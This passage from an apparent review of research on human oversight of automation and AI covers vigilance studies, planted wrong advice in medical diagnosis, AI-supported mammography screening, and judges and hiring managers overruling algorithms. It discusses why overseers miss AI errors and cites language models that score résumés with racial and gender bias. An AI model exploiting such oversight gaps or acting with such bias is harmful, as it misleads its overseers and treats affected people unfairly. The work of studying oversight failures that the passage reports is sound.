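This suggests that a person who takes over from a failed AI agent, which chooses and carries out actions, will do worse than one who takes over from a failed AI adviser. The size of the effect outside the laboratory is uncertain. Jamieson and Skraaning (2019) looked for the same trade-off in complex work settings and didn't find it. Professionals in a realistic control room have procedures, colleagues and years of knowledge about the plant, which students at a desktop simulator lack.

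### Rare targets

In the simulator experiments, people missed failures while they were busy with other tasks. Psychologists who study visual search have run experiments without other tasks or automation, varying only how often there is something to find. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images that resembled luggage X-rays. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

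Fleck and Mitroff (2007) could not reproduce the effect when people could correct their previous answer. They concluded that people had got used to pressing "nothing there" and often knew at once that they had pressed it too quickly. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) used harder images that were closer to real luggage, and found that people kept missing rare targets even when they could correct their answers.

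Results from radiologists appear to conflict. Gur and colleagues (2003) varied the share of chest images with an abnormality from 2% to 28% and found no significant effect on accuracy. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) inserted test mammograms into a clinic's ordinary workload, where cancer is rare, and radiologists missed 30% of the cancers, compared with 12% when they saw the same images in a set where half of the cases had cancer.

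Gur and colleagues measured how well readers' ratings separated normal from abnormal images, which doesn't change if readers only become more reluctant to report a problem. Evans and colleagues instead counted missed cancers, which increase with that reluctance. Wolfe's later experiments also indicate that when targets are rare, people mostly become more reluctant to say "yes", and their ability to tell targets from non-targets changes little.

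If so, the rarity effect is partly the threshold shift that maximises accuracy according to signal detection theory. This shift becomes a serious fault when a miss does far more harm than a false alarm, as in cancer screening. Reviewers of a very reliable AI will probably show the same reluctance to flag errors, since it doesn't depend on who or what produced the rare targets. Whether they miss 30% or 80% of errors as a result depends on how much the errors stand out.

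### Is complacency a cause or a label?

The gauge-watching experiments gave "complacency" a scientific standing that some researchers think it doesn't deserve. Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human Factors and Folk Models*, called it a folk concept, a word everyone feels they understand but that only renames what it should explain. For example, complacency is given as the reason an operator missed a failure, when the missed failure is itself the evidence of complacency.

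They had a point about how people used the word "complacency". The coders of NASA's aviation incident database, whom Parasuraman and colleagues quote, defined it as "self-satisfaction which may result in non-vigilance", based on an unjustified assumption that the system is fine. That definition gives no way to measure the self-satisfaction.

Blaming an accident on complacency can also end an investigation too early. In 1995 the cruise ship Royal Majesty ran aground near Nantucket, about 17 miles off course. Soon after the ship left Bermuda, its satellite receiver had lost its signal and switched to estimating the position from speed and heading. The officers did not notice for more than a day. Reviewers have cited the case as an example of complacency. Lützhöft and Dekker (2002), in *On Your Watch*, retell it from the crew's point of view and argue that automation creates new ways to go wrong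 and delays people in discovering and repairing errors. An investigator who accepts complacency as the explanation has little reason to ask why the display made the switch so easy to overlook.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2008) replied to this line of criticism by defending the related concepts of trust, mental workload and situation awareness (a person's grasp of what is going on in the system). They argued that each has a large experimental literature and that researchers can measure each one separately from the accidents it helps to explain. The obvious way to measure complacency separately is to record where people look.

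Bagheri and Jamieson took that measure, and their data don't fully support either side. The people with constant, highly reliable automation looked at the gauges less often, and in general people who went longer between looks caught fewer failures. But the extra time this group left between looks grew for only three blocks and then shrank, whereas a theory of creeping complacency predicts continued growth. The group didn't report more trust in the automation than other groups did, although with six people per group a real difference could easily have gone undetected. They were also the least confident in their own monitoring, which is hard to reconcile with self-satisfaction.

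Researchers can avoid this circularity by comparing how often people looked with how often they should have looked, but few have done this, so many published claims of complacency show only that people missed things. For predicting how people will oversee AI, the cause of a miss matters more than its label. Alberdi and colleagues make a similar complaint about the term "over-reliance", which they think can misdescribe why errors happen.

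### When looking is not enough

In almost all of these experiments, the evidence of failure was on the screen and a trained person could read it in a second or two, so the experiments are good evidence about attention. An engineer who supervises several AI agents while answering email is in much the same position as the volunteer with the joystick, and will probably miss visible errors for the same reason, however capable the agents are.

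In 1993, people caught nearly everything when watching the gauges was their only task. That encouraging result is much less likely to carry over to overseeing highly capable AI, because it depended on a displaced pointer being recognisable at a glance. A reviewer who gives full attention to an AI's proof or legal argument may still be unable to tell that it is wrong.

Tan et al. describe a related difficulty, in which automation gets worse without any sign that its state has changed. Operators must then infer the decline from scattered, partly random errors while they work. This is hard even for an overseer who recognises every error. If a system's error rate doubles from 1% to 2%, such an overseer would have to check roughly 800 outputs to have an 80% chance of noticing, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. An overseer who recognises only some of the errors would have to check more.

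An incident at Lisbon's air traffic control centre shows how checking can fail even when the person checking is paying attention. For 21 minutes, incompatible software made the radar display show an aircraft in the wrong place. The controller noticed that the aircraft did not seem to be flying as instructed and asked the pilot for its heading. The pilot answered 203 degrees, but the radar showed 226. The controller then suspected a mix-up of identification codes, checked the flight records, called the flight data section, and found that the code was correct. The controller went back to trusting the radar after ruling out every human mistake that came to mind.

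When the pilot reported a collision warning and asked to descend, the controller saw no conflict on the screen but approved the descent, which put the aircraft in the path of another. Three incident experts later needed 18 minutes of discussion to work out what the controller should have done, even though they already knew that the radar had been wrong.

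## Medical experiments with planted wrong advice

Advice is harder to check in medical experiments than in flight simulators, and in this respect the medical experiments are closer to overseeing a capable AI. A pilot can check a false fire warning with a glance at the engine instruments, but a radiologist who doubts a suggested diagnosis has to read the image again, and may still be unsure afterwards. Even so, experimenters tend to plant errors that a trained reader could catch.

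### Mammograms with a supposed AI

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each image. Its first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists some reason to trust it, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The last column below combines the other two in those proportions.

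| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong | Overall, with 30% of suggestions wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists rated fewer than half of the images correctly when the suggestion was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were the most likely to follow the system when it rated an image as more suspicious than it was. In a clinic, that error could mean calling a healthy woman back for tests.

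The radiologists also disagreed with correct suggestions about a fifth of the time. Someone who accepted every suggestion would have rated 70% of the 40 images correctly, more than either of the less experienced groups did. Those readers therefore accepted too many wrong suggestions and too few correct ones. Some of their disagreements may have been reasonable, since choosing between neighbouring BI-RADS categories is partly a matter of judgement.

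Radiologists also make omission errors, missing cancers that the AI did not mark. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports on an eye-tracking study in which readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they found, fell from 71% to 39% when the AI missed the cancer. The readers also looked at those cancers less often and for less time, so at least part of the problem was that they searched less. That problem isn't limited to mediocre AI, since a better record would give readers even less reason to search.

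### Whether the advice has to come from a machine

In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) gave 265 physicians eight chest X-rays, each with a short case description and diagnostic advice. Each physician received wrong advice on two of the eight cases. Human experts wrote all the advice, but some physicians saw it labelled as coming from an AI system and others as coming from an experienced radiologist.

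The label did not significantly affect the physicians' accuracy, but the quality of the advice had a large effect. The 138 radiologists did 40% better with accurate advice than with inaccurate advice, and the 127 physicians from internal and emergency medicine did 38% better. Among the radiologists, 28% gave a wrong diagnosis every time the advice was wrong, and another 28% were never misled. For the other physicians, the shares were 42% and 17%.

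Radiologists rated the same advice lower when they thought it came from an AI, but they followed it just as much, even when it was wrong.

Much of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be a general tendency to follow plausible advice, whoever gives it. Gaube and colleagues suggest that the advice acted as an anchor, an early piece of information that pulls later judgements towards it, and that physicians then looked for features that fitted it. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a supporting study in which clinicians deferred more to an AI's suggestion when they saw it before forming their own judgement. If anchoring is the main cause, the bias should persist with highly capable AI, because it doesn't depend on what people believe about machines. Making people commit to an answer before they see the AI's would then help more than teaching them to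 be sceptical of AI.

The experiment can't show whether people would defer more to an AI with an excellent record, because its physicians had no experience with the supposed AI. Someone who has seen an AI give ten thousand right answers has a stronger reason to trust it than to trust most colleagues.

### A pathology system's own mistakes

Most of these researchers invent the wrong advice, but *Stuck on Suggestions* describes an experiment with a working AI. Twenty-eight pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with the AI's estimate. The researchers had trained the AI on one set of images and used it on images from three sets. It was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

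With the AI, the experts' average error fell from about 14.4 percentage points to 12.0. But slightly more estimates crossed 25%, a threshold that matters for DNA sequencing, in the wrong direction than in the right one. In 38 of the 560 assessments (7%), an expert who had been on the correct side alone followed the AI to the wrong side, while in 29 an expert who had been on the wrong side followed it to the correct one.

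The 7% is a share of all assessments, including those where the AI was right and those where the expert was already wrong, so the chance that an expert will follow a wrong suggestion must be higher. But the AI probably didn't cause all 38 reversals. Pathologists often disagree about tumour cell percentages, and some of these experts would presumably have given a different answer two weeks later without any AI.

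The researchers also measured anchoring. In their final estimates, the experts gave a weight of 0.44 to the AI's figure and 0.55 to their own earlier estimate. The weight on the AI's figure was 0.48 with a ten-second countdown on the screen and 0.41 without one. Reversals were no more common with the countdown, but their average error was 28 points, compared with 19 without it.

Whether 0.44 is too much weight depends on how accurate the AI is. Two independent and equally accurate estimates should be weighted equally. If the AI's typical error were half the expert's, the best weight for the AI's estimate would be 0.8, and an expert who gave it 0.44 would be relying on it too little. But experts moved towards the AI's estimate even when it was poor, though less than when it was good, and this does look like a bias.

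### Wrong advice from language models

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) tested whether physicians with AI training still follow a language model's errors when using the model is voluntary. According to NEJM Clinician's summary, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI literacy programme worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o). The researchers randomly assigned them to receive error-free suggestions or suggestions with deliberate, clinically significant errors. About 70% of each group consulted the model, and the group with flawed suggestions did significantly worse.

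The training therefore didn't fully protect physicians from the model's errors, but the trial had no untrained group, so we can't tell whether it helped. Some physicians never consulted the model, so the errors probably misled those who read them more than the difference between the groups suggests. Both groups had access to the model, so the trial compared bad advice with good advice rather than with no advice.

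Wrong advice can leave health professionals worse off than having no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026) describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals who were significantly less accurate with wrong AI advice than without any. *Stuck on Suggestions* cites a 2017 meta-analysis in which faulty decision aids made a wrong clinical judgement 26% more likely.

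Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, used a language model's own errors. Forty-six physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions about dermatology. After answering each one alone, they saw the model's answer, with passages it cited from guidelines and a textbook, and could change theirs. The published counts imply this breakdown:

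| | Model right (644 decisions) | Model wrong (92 decisions) | All 736 decisions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Physicians alone | 73% | 52% | 70.8% |
| Physicians with the model | 90% | 34% | 82.6% |

If Chanda and colleagues had recorded only the second row, their results would look as alarming as the mammography experiment, with accuracy 56 points lower when the model was wrong. But 21 of those points were there before anyone saw the model's answer, because the model tended to fail on questions that physicians also found hard. The wrong answers lowered accuracy from 52% to 34%, on one decision in eight. The right answers raised it from 73% to 90% on the other seven. Altogether, physicians corrected 110 of their answers and spoiled 23. (Some of the improvement may have come simply from thinking again, as there was no group that reconsidered without the model.)

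Physicians resisted wrong answers much more often when the citations looked weak to them. When they had been right and the model was wrong, they kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases where they judged that no citation supported the model, but in only 8 of 23 where they judged that at least one did. These numbers are small. The researchers also did not vary the citations, so physicians who already found an answer convincing may have read its citations more generously.

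### Susceptibility and net harm

Calculating whether an aid does more harm than good requires four numbers. Let u be people's accuracy alone, r their accuracy when the aid is right, w their accuracy when it is wrong, and a the aid's reliability. The aid's net effect on accuracy is

ar + (1 − a)w − u.

Experimenters who plant errors set the value of *a* themselves, and many don't measure *u*. They report the difference between *r* and *w*, which measures how susceptible people are to the aid's errors. That difference can be very large even when the aid helps a lot.

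In Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, the inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of images correctly when the aid's suggestion was right (r) and 19.8% when it was wrong (w). Suppose they would have rated 65% correctly alone. With 30% of suggestions wrong, the aid would lower their accuracy by about three percentage points. If they remained equally susceptible, so that r and w stayed the same, the aid would raise their accuracy by almost nine points with 10% of suggestions wrong and by 14 points with 1% wrong.

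If the AI were 99% reliable and the radiologists stopped catching its errors, their average accuracy would fall by only 0.2 points. Someone who tracked only that average would probably not notice that oversight had failed.

In reality, r and w would probably change as the system improved. A 30% error rate is much higher than a capable system's, and frequent errors can keep people alert, as recent failures seemed to do in the gauge-watching experiments. Ten correct suggestions are also a short record. Radiologists who had seen thousands might be more likely to follow the next wrong one, so experiments like this may underestimate how readily people would follow a highly reliable AI's mistakes.

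These experiments may also make errors look too easy to catch. An experimenter can attach a wrong suggestion to any image, including one that most readers would have rated correctly on their own. A real system's errors may be concentrated on cases that people also find hard, as the dermatology model's were. Gaube and colleagues' results varied widely from case to case, and wrong advice did particular damage where physicians have known blind spots, such as behind the heart and at the top of the lungs. If a capable AI's few errors fall mainly in its overseers' blind spots, planted-error experiments will overestimate how often the overseers catch them.

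A group that is highly susceptible to wrong advice should not necessarily avoid the aid. Wrong advice can mislead people more when they know less, but right advice can also help them more. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025), suggestions from a language model improved the diagnoses of less experienced physicians but not those of specialists. Biased answers from the model markedly reduced that gain.

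When a system is very reliable, it is still hard to study how people handle its errors without planting some. Dratsch and colleagues planted 12 errors in 40 cases. If a system errs once in a thousand cases, a researcher would need about 12,000 cases to see that many natural errors.

### The Swedish screening trial

AI support produced much better results when researchers tested it in ordinary screening practice. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or standard reading by two radiologists.

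In the procedure that Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023) describe in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, the AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of examinations at each score. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score, but they read each image first without the AI's marks on suspicious areas, then with any marks it had made. For the 1% of examinations with the highest risk, they were told to call the woman back unless the AI had obviously raised a false alarm.

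AI-supported screening found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard reading. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom the radiologists correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups, so the extra detections did not bring more false alarms. If radiologists had been overlooking many more cancers with the AI, more should have been found between screening rounds. The rate of these interval cancers was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a difference that was not statistically significant. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) add in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected* that the radiologists did 44% fewer readings in the AI group.

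Two other studies support the Swedish result. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026) describes a Korean study in which single radiologists found 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.01 without. This comparison helps isolate the effect of AI, because the Swedish researchers both added AI and removed many of the second readings. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, cites a randomised trial of 685 colonoscopy patients, in which AI raised the share of patients in whom doctors found a precancerous growth from 40.4% to 54.8%.

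Sánchez concludes that the evidence that AI helps in detection tasks comes from randomised trials, while the evidence that it harms comes from smaller or weaker studies. In one of those studies, endoscopists' unaided detection fell after they had used AI routinely. But in the one randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis that Sánchez found, access to a model did not significantly help physicians, even though the model scored higher than they did.

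### How both results can be true

The Swedish researchers compared two ways of running a screening programme, but did not test how often radiologists followed the AI when it was wrong. Radiologists in the trial could have been as biased as those in the experiments and still found more cancers overall.

Suppose a radiologist working alone finds 71% of cancers. With an AI, the radiologist finds 85% of the cancers that the AI flags but only 39% of those it misses. The 71% and 39% come from the eye-tracking study, and the 85% is made up. If the AI flags 70% of cancers, the radiologist finds about 71% in total, the same as without it. If the AI flags 90%, the radiologist finds about 80%. The automation bias is the same in both cases, and the radiologist overlooks 61% of the cancers that the AI misses.

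The Swedish AI was closer to the second case. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (2026) reports that the version in the trial gave its top risk score to 87.1% of the cancers that Norwegian radiologists had found at screening. The AI gave the same score to 45% of the cancers that were found between screenings, so it could also point radiologists to some cancers they would otherwise have missed.

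The procedure probably helped too. The radiologists looked at each image before seeing the AI's marks, which may have reduced anchoring, although they could already see the risk score. Fifteen of the 16 radiologists had more than two years' experience in breast imaging, and the riskiest examinations got a second reader.

Neither kind of study involves an AI far better than its overseers. The supposed AI in the mammography experiment was right on 70% of the test images, and real screening AI performs about as well as radiologists. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* covers another prospective trial, in which AI alone detected about as many cancers as standard reading by two radiologists.

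The Swedish trial also doesn't show how well radiologists oversee the AI when it gives a low risk score. If 87% of cancers get the top score, at the trial's detection rate about one in 18 examinations with that score contains a cancer, compared with about one in 1,100 of the rest. A radiologist reading the rest almost never finds a cancer and knows that the AI gave each image a lower score, so both the rarity of cancers and automation bias could lead to misses. The interval cancer rate suggests that any such misses did not outweigh the AI's benefits, but it can't show whether radiologists became worse at finding the cancers that the AI scored low. To find out, researchers would need to know how often two unaided radiologists find such cancers, but the trial's procedure did not include running the AI on the control group's images to identify them.

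## Records of judges and hiring managers who overrule algorithms

Judges and hiring managers often see an algorithm's recommendation before they make a decision, and courts and employers keep records of what they decide. Economists have used these records to study whether overriding the algorithm improved the results. The judges and managers were doing their ordinary jobs, and nobody planted errors in the algorithm's advice. They often rejected that advice, and many would have got better results by rejecting it less.

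### The outcomes nobody observes

When a judge overrules an algorithm and detains a defendant before trial, no one can find out whether the defendant would have skipped court or committed a crime if released. Similarly, an employer can't find out how an applicant it turned down would have done in the job. Researchers call this the *selective labels problem*, because the decision determines which outcomes they can see.

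Guesses about the missing outcomes can support almost any conclusion about how judges compare with an algorithm. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied bail judges in a large American city in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*. The share of judges who did worse than the algorithm ranged from 0% to 98%, depending on whether they assumed that all the detained defendants would have behaved well if released or that all would have misbehaved.

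Judges face the same gap when they try to learn from experience. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, points out that a mistake becomes visible only when the decision was lenient and something bad happened. A judge may hear about a released defendant who robs a shop, but never learns that a detained one would have gone back to work. Someone who blocks an AI agent's command likewise can't find out that it was harmless, unless they can run it safely in a copy of the system.

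Researchers can get round the problem by randomising which cases come with the advice. Suppose a court shows the judge a risk score for a random 1,000 of 2,000 defendants, and the judge releases 750 from each group. Without the score, 150 of the released defendants misbehave and 600 don't. With it, 140 misbehave and 610 don't. Random assignment makes the groups alike, so about the same number of people in each would have behaved well if released. With the score, the judge therefore wrongly released ten fewer people and wrongly detained about ten fewer. Researchers can work this out without knowing which people those were. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) proves that this kind of comparison works and applies it to a court in Wisconsin.

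Where nobody randomised the advice, researchers compare judges who receive similar cases, or defendants whose scores fall just either side of a cut-off.

### How accurate the court tools were

Most of the court tools were simple. The one Kentucky used from 2011 to 2013, which McKay reproduces, was a checklist of 12 yes/no questions. A defendant got seven points for having another case pending, two for earlier misdemeanour convictions and one for lacking a verified means of support. Officials told the judge only whether the total was low, moderate or high.

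Commercial tools weren't necessarily more accurate than ordinary people or simple formulas. In *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*, Dressel and Farid (2018) tested COMPAS, a widely used commercial tool, on defendants from Florida. COMPAS correctly predicted whether they would reoffend within two years about 65% of the time. Online volunteers who read a short description of each defendant were right about 63% of the time, and a formula using only age and number of previous convictions did about as well as COMPAS.

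In their reply, *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) repeated the experiment and got nearly identical results when volunteers were told after each answer whether they were right. Without that feedback, which judges rarely get, algorithms did clearly better than people. Algorithms also did better when both had more information about each defendant. So these tools were probably better than unaided people, but only slightly.

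Reoffending is also hard for anyone to predict. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019), a study of sentencing in Virginia, found that even under ideal conditions a model could explain less than 3% of the variation in reoffending. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, the published figures imply that about 29% of the defendants whom judges released against the tool's advice later misbehaved, compared with about 14% of those released on its advice. The tool did separate riskier defendants from safer ones, but most of those released against its advice did not misbehave.

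A recommendation to detain depends partly on a policy about how much risk to accept. Researchers have to judge overrides by their results over many cases, because one defendant's good behavior after release doesn't show that the recommendation was wrong.

### How often judges overrule

In 2002, Virginia introduced a risk score to identify the lowest-risk 25% of people convicted of drug, larceny or fraud offences. The state's guidelines recommended probation or another lighter sentence for this group. Stevenson and Doleac compared defendants on either side of the cut-off. Those who just qualified for the lighter sentence were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. The score clearly influenced judges, but they followed the recommendation for fewer than half of the defendants who qualified.

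Stevenson and Doleac also compared eligible and ineligible offenders before and after the change. The overall incarceration rate for eligible offenders stayed the same, and they found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. Judges appeared to use the scores less over time.

Kentucky's judges resisted even more. A 2011 law recommended release without money bail for every defendant with a low or moderate risk score, about 90% of cases. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) analysed about 131,000 cases and compared these defendants with high-risk defendants, who got no such recommendation. The share of low- and moderate-risk defendants who avoided money bail rose by 15 points, from 31%, so judges still demanded money in more than half of the cases where the law recommended against it. To overrule the recommendation, they only had to give an official a brief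 reason over the phone, such as "flight risk". Stevenson and Doleac (2018) estimate that full compliance would have raised the share of defendants who got out of jail before trial by 37 points, but it rose by four, from 63% to 67%.

The recommendation's effect is puzzling because most judges already knew the risk level. Albright estimates that the recommendation itself, apart from any new information about risk, increased lenient decisions by 30–40% for defendants near the cut-off. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 points for people with a misdemeanour charge and no risk factors, whom any judge would recognise as low risk. Albright argues that the recommendation gave judges cover, because some of the blame would fall on the legislature if a released defendant committed a crime.

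Elections seem to have a similar effect. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before the vote, judges up for re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their behaviour returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct rates barely changed.

If people follow advice because it protects them, they may do so without believing it. That kind of deference should persist as AI becomes more capable, and it could grow, because overruling a system with an excellent record is harder to defend.

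### Whether the overrides helped

Angelova and colleagues' main analysis covers 37,855 cases before 62 judges between 2016 and 2020. Judges overruled 12% of the algorithm's recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain.

A judge might overrule the algorithm only because they want to release more people than its designers did. To separate that preference from skill, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they compared those decisions with releasing the 80% who had the lowest risk scores.

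The judge had detained some of that 80%, so the researchers had to estimate how those people would have behaved if released. The court assigned cases almost at random, which gave each judge a similar mix of defendants. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given score, so their results came close to showing how that whole group would behave. The researchers extended the trend across judges to a release rate of 100%.

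Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, a figure they repeat in the journal version. On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points. About 69% of the judges did worse than if they had chosen at random whom to release, though this estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 14 points. Among the defendants whom judges released, 15.9% misbehaved. The researchers estimate that the rate would have been 14.7% if judges had released everyone.

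The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. They overruled it about as often as their colleagues, so a court could not have identified them by their override rates. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on defendants' mental health, drug problems and finances, while the others put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also became more likely to detain low-risk people after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a violent offence while on release.

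The Wisconsin trial suggests the opposite. In Dane County, a tool called the Public Safety Assessment recommended either cash bail or a signature bond, which releases a defendant without a deposit. The researchers randomised whether the judge saw the recommendation.

| Judge's decision | Without the recommendation (943 cases) | With the recommendation (948 cases) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same as the tool's | 69.9% | 75.5% |
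| More lenient | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Harsher | 9.4% | 7.4% |

Showing the judge the tool's recommendation removed fewer than one in five of their disagreements and did not make the judge's decisions more accurate. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the tool alone would have made significantly more mistakes than the judge in predicting missed court dates and violent crime, mainly by imposing cash bail on people who would have behaved well, so the judge's resistance to its recommendations does not show underreliance. A large language model tested in the tool's place also did worse than the judge.

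The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Angelova and colleagues tested how well an algorithm ranks defendants, while Ben-Michael and colleagues tested an algorithm's actual recommendations, which also depend on how strict its designers made it. The Dane County tool recommended cash bail for about 36% of defendants, and the judge imposed it on about 25%. When most defendants would behave well, a strict cut-off produces many needless bail orders even if the ranking is good. A single judge heard all the cases, according to The Good Men Project, and that judge may also have been unusually good.

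### Hiring managers' exceptions

The best-known evidence from hiring is *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018), a study of 15 firms that introduced a computerised test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The software rated each applicant green, yellow or red. After the firms adopted it, new employees stayed about 15% longer. Managers could still make exceptions, for example by hiring a yellow applicant when a green one was available. Among managers with similar pools of applicants, those who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner.

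Nobody knows how long the rejected green applicants would have stayed. But the firms hired some of them later, and these people stayed longer than the yellow applicants whom managers had chosen ahead of them. This is good evidence that many exceptions were mistakes, at least if the firms wanted to keep their staff.

Professionals who make exceptions aren't always wrong, though. Angelova and colleagues cite a study in which most departures from guidelines for treating an irregular heartbeat had no measurable justification. But they also cite one in which doctors and their close relatives followed medication guidelines less often than other people did, perhaps because they knew more.

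### Language models as screeners

Newer hiring tools can interview applicants as well as score them. In *Better Together*, Aka, Palikot and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned about 37,000 applicants for a junior programming job to ordinary résumé screening or to an interview with a language model. Recruiters used the results to choose 35 people from each group for a final interview with a person who didn't know which screening they had gone through. Of those chosen from the AI interview group, 54% passed, compared with 34% of those from the résumé group.

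That is a difference of about seven people, with a standard error of 12 percentage points. Two of the researchers also work for the company that makes the tool. The result is promising, but the trial compared two sources of information and did not assess individual overrides, so it doesn't show whether recruiters would have done better by following the AI more closely.

Aka and colleagues also cite evidence of bias in language models. In one experiment, models scored women's résumés higher than comparable résumés but scored Black men's lower. In another, models recommended lower-paying jobs to women and to Mexican workers.

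A human reviewer may not correct such biases. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, had 528 people choose between job candidates with help from a simulated AI. Without the AI, or with one that had no racial preference, participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the AI favoured one race, participants also favoured candidates of that race in up to 90% of cases. Some followed the biased advice even when they thought it was poor.

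This is strong evidence that people copy biased recommendations when the candidates are equally qualified, as they were in this experiment. It is weaker evidence about cases where the AI prefers a clearly weaker candidate, because a reviewer could notice that. Even a competent reviewer can't see bias in a single choice between two equal candidates. If an AI preferred one group in 60% of such choices, a reviewer would need to see about 200 choices to have an 80% chance of noticing. An employer that tallies the AI's choices across all its reviewers would notice much sooner.

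### Too little deference and too much

The judges and managers overruled algorithms that would often have led to better decisions, while the people in the résumé experiment copied an AI that treated candidates unfairly. A likely reason is that the judges and managers had opinions of their own. A judge has read the file and may have thousands of earlier cases in mind, but a volunteer comparing two equally good résumés has little reason to prefer either candidate.

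A recent experiment with language models supports this explanation. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran trivia tournaments in which teams of experienced players gave their own answer, saw answers from two AI teammates and made a final choice. Teams failed to adopt a correct AI answer 3.9% of the time and gave up a correct answer for the AI's wrong one 1.7% of the time. When one of the AIs agreed with a team's wrong answer, the first rate rose to 64.5%. The players seem to have treated agreement as confirmation, which matches what Romeo and Conti found in some of the studies they reviewed.

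If this pattern holds for highly capable AI, overseers will mostly reject outputs that contradict their own views and accept the rest. By the break-even rule, these rejections will do more harm as the AI improves. Overseers will still miss errors on questions where they have no view or share the AI's mistake.

People overseeing highly capable AI may not underrely on it as often as judges did in the court records, because the judges had good reason to doubt a 12-question checklist. People who have watched an AI outperform them for months will probably overrule it less. But the judges Angelova and colleagues studied worked in a city that had used risk scores since the mid-2000s, and most of them still made decisions worse by overruling the algorithm. This may be because they never saw what would have happened if they had followed it.

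### Overruling for goals the algorithm does not measure

All of these comparisons score judges and hiring managers on the outcome the algorithm predicts, such as reoffending or how long an employee stays. People may overrule an algorithm because they care about something else, so a worse score doesn't necessarily mean a worse decision.

Virginia's risk score counted youth against offenders because young people reoffend more, while judges have traditionally treated youth as a reason for leniency because they consider young people less to blame. A judge who gives a 19-year-old thief probation despite a high score may agree that the risk of reoffending is higher than the guidelines accept and still think prison undeserved. Stevenson and Doleac estimate that the tool raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older ones, and that full compliance would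 have raised it by 15. In the journal version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) describe the judges' departures as systematic and "suggestive of alternative objectives". They also find that strict adherence would have reduced incarceration overall, so the judges' departures led to more incarceration even though they favoured the young.

The objection is weaker for the bail judges Angelova and colleagues studied, because the law there allowed them to consider only the risk of pretrial misconduct. Angelova and colleagues also checked whether the judges were pursuing some other reasonable aim. When they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, 91% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. The results were similar within groups of defendants of the same race or age. About a third of the judges produced smaller racial disparities than the algorithm did, but these tended to be the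 more accurate judges, so concern for racial fairness doesn't explain the others' poor results.

In firms that recorded workers' output, Hoffman, Kahn and Li found no sign that managers who made more exceptions hired more productive people. They checked because a manager could reasonably prefer an excellent worker who leaves after a year to a mediocre one who stays for three.

Judges can also use their discretion for goals that few people would defend. In Virginia, they were more likely to be lenient to white defendants with high risk scores than to Black defendants with the same scores. The same discretion let judges spare young defendants, and an override rate can't be used to tell these two uses apart.

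More capable AI will not remove the need for value judgements. Even a perfect forecast that a 19-year-old will steal again doesn't settle how much punishment the first theft deserves. Developers could tell a system to take youth into account, but people would still disagree about how much it should matter. Anyone who measures how well people oversee such a system needs to decide beforehand which reasons for overruling it are legitimate. Otherwise they will count some principled decisions as errors, and overseers will be able to excuse mistakes by claiming they were value judgements.

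## Experiments with systems that match or beat the person

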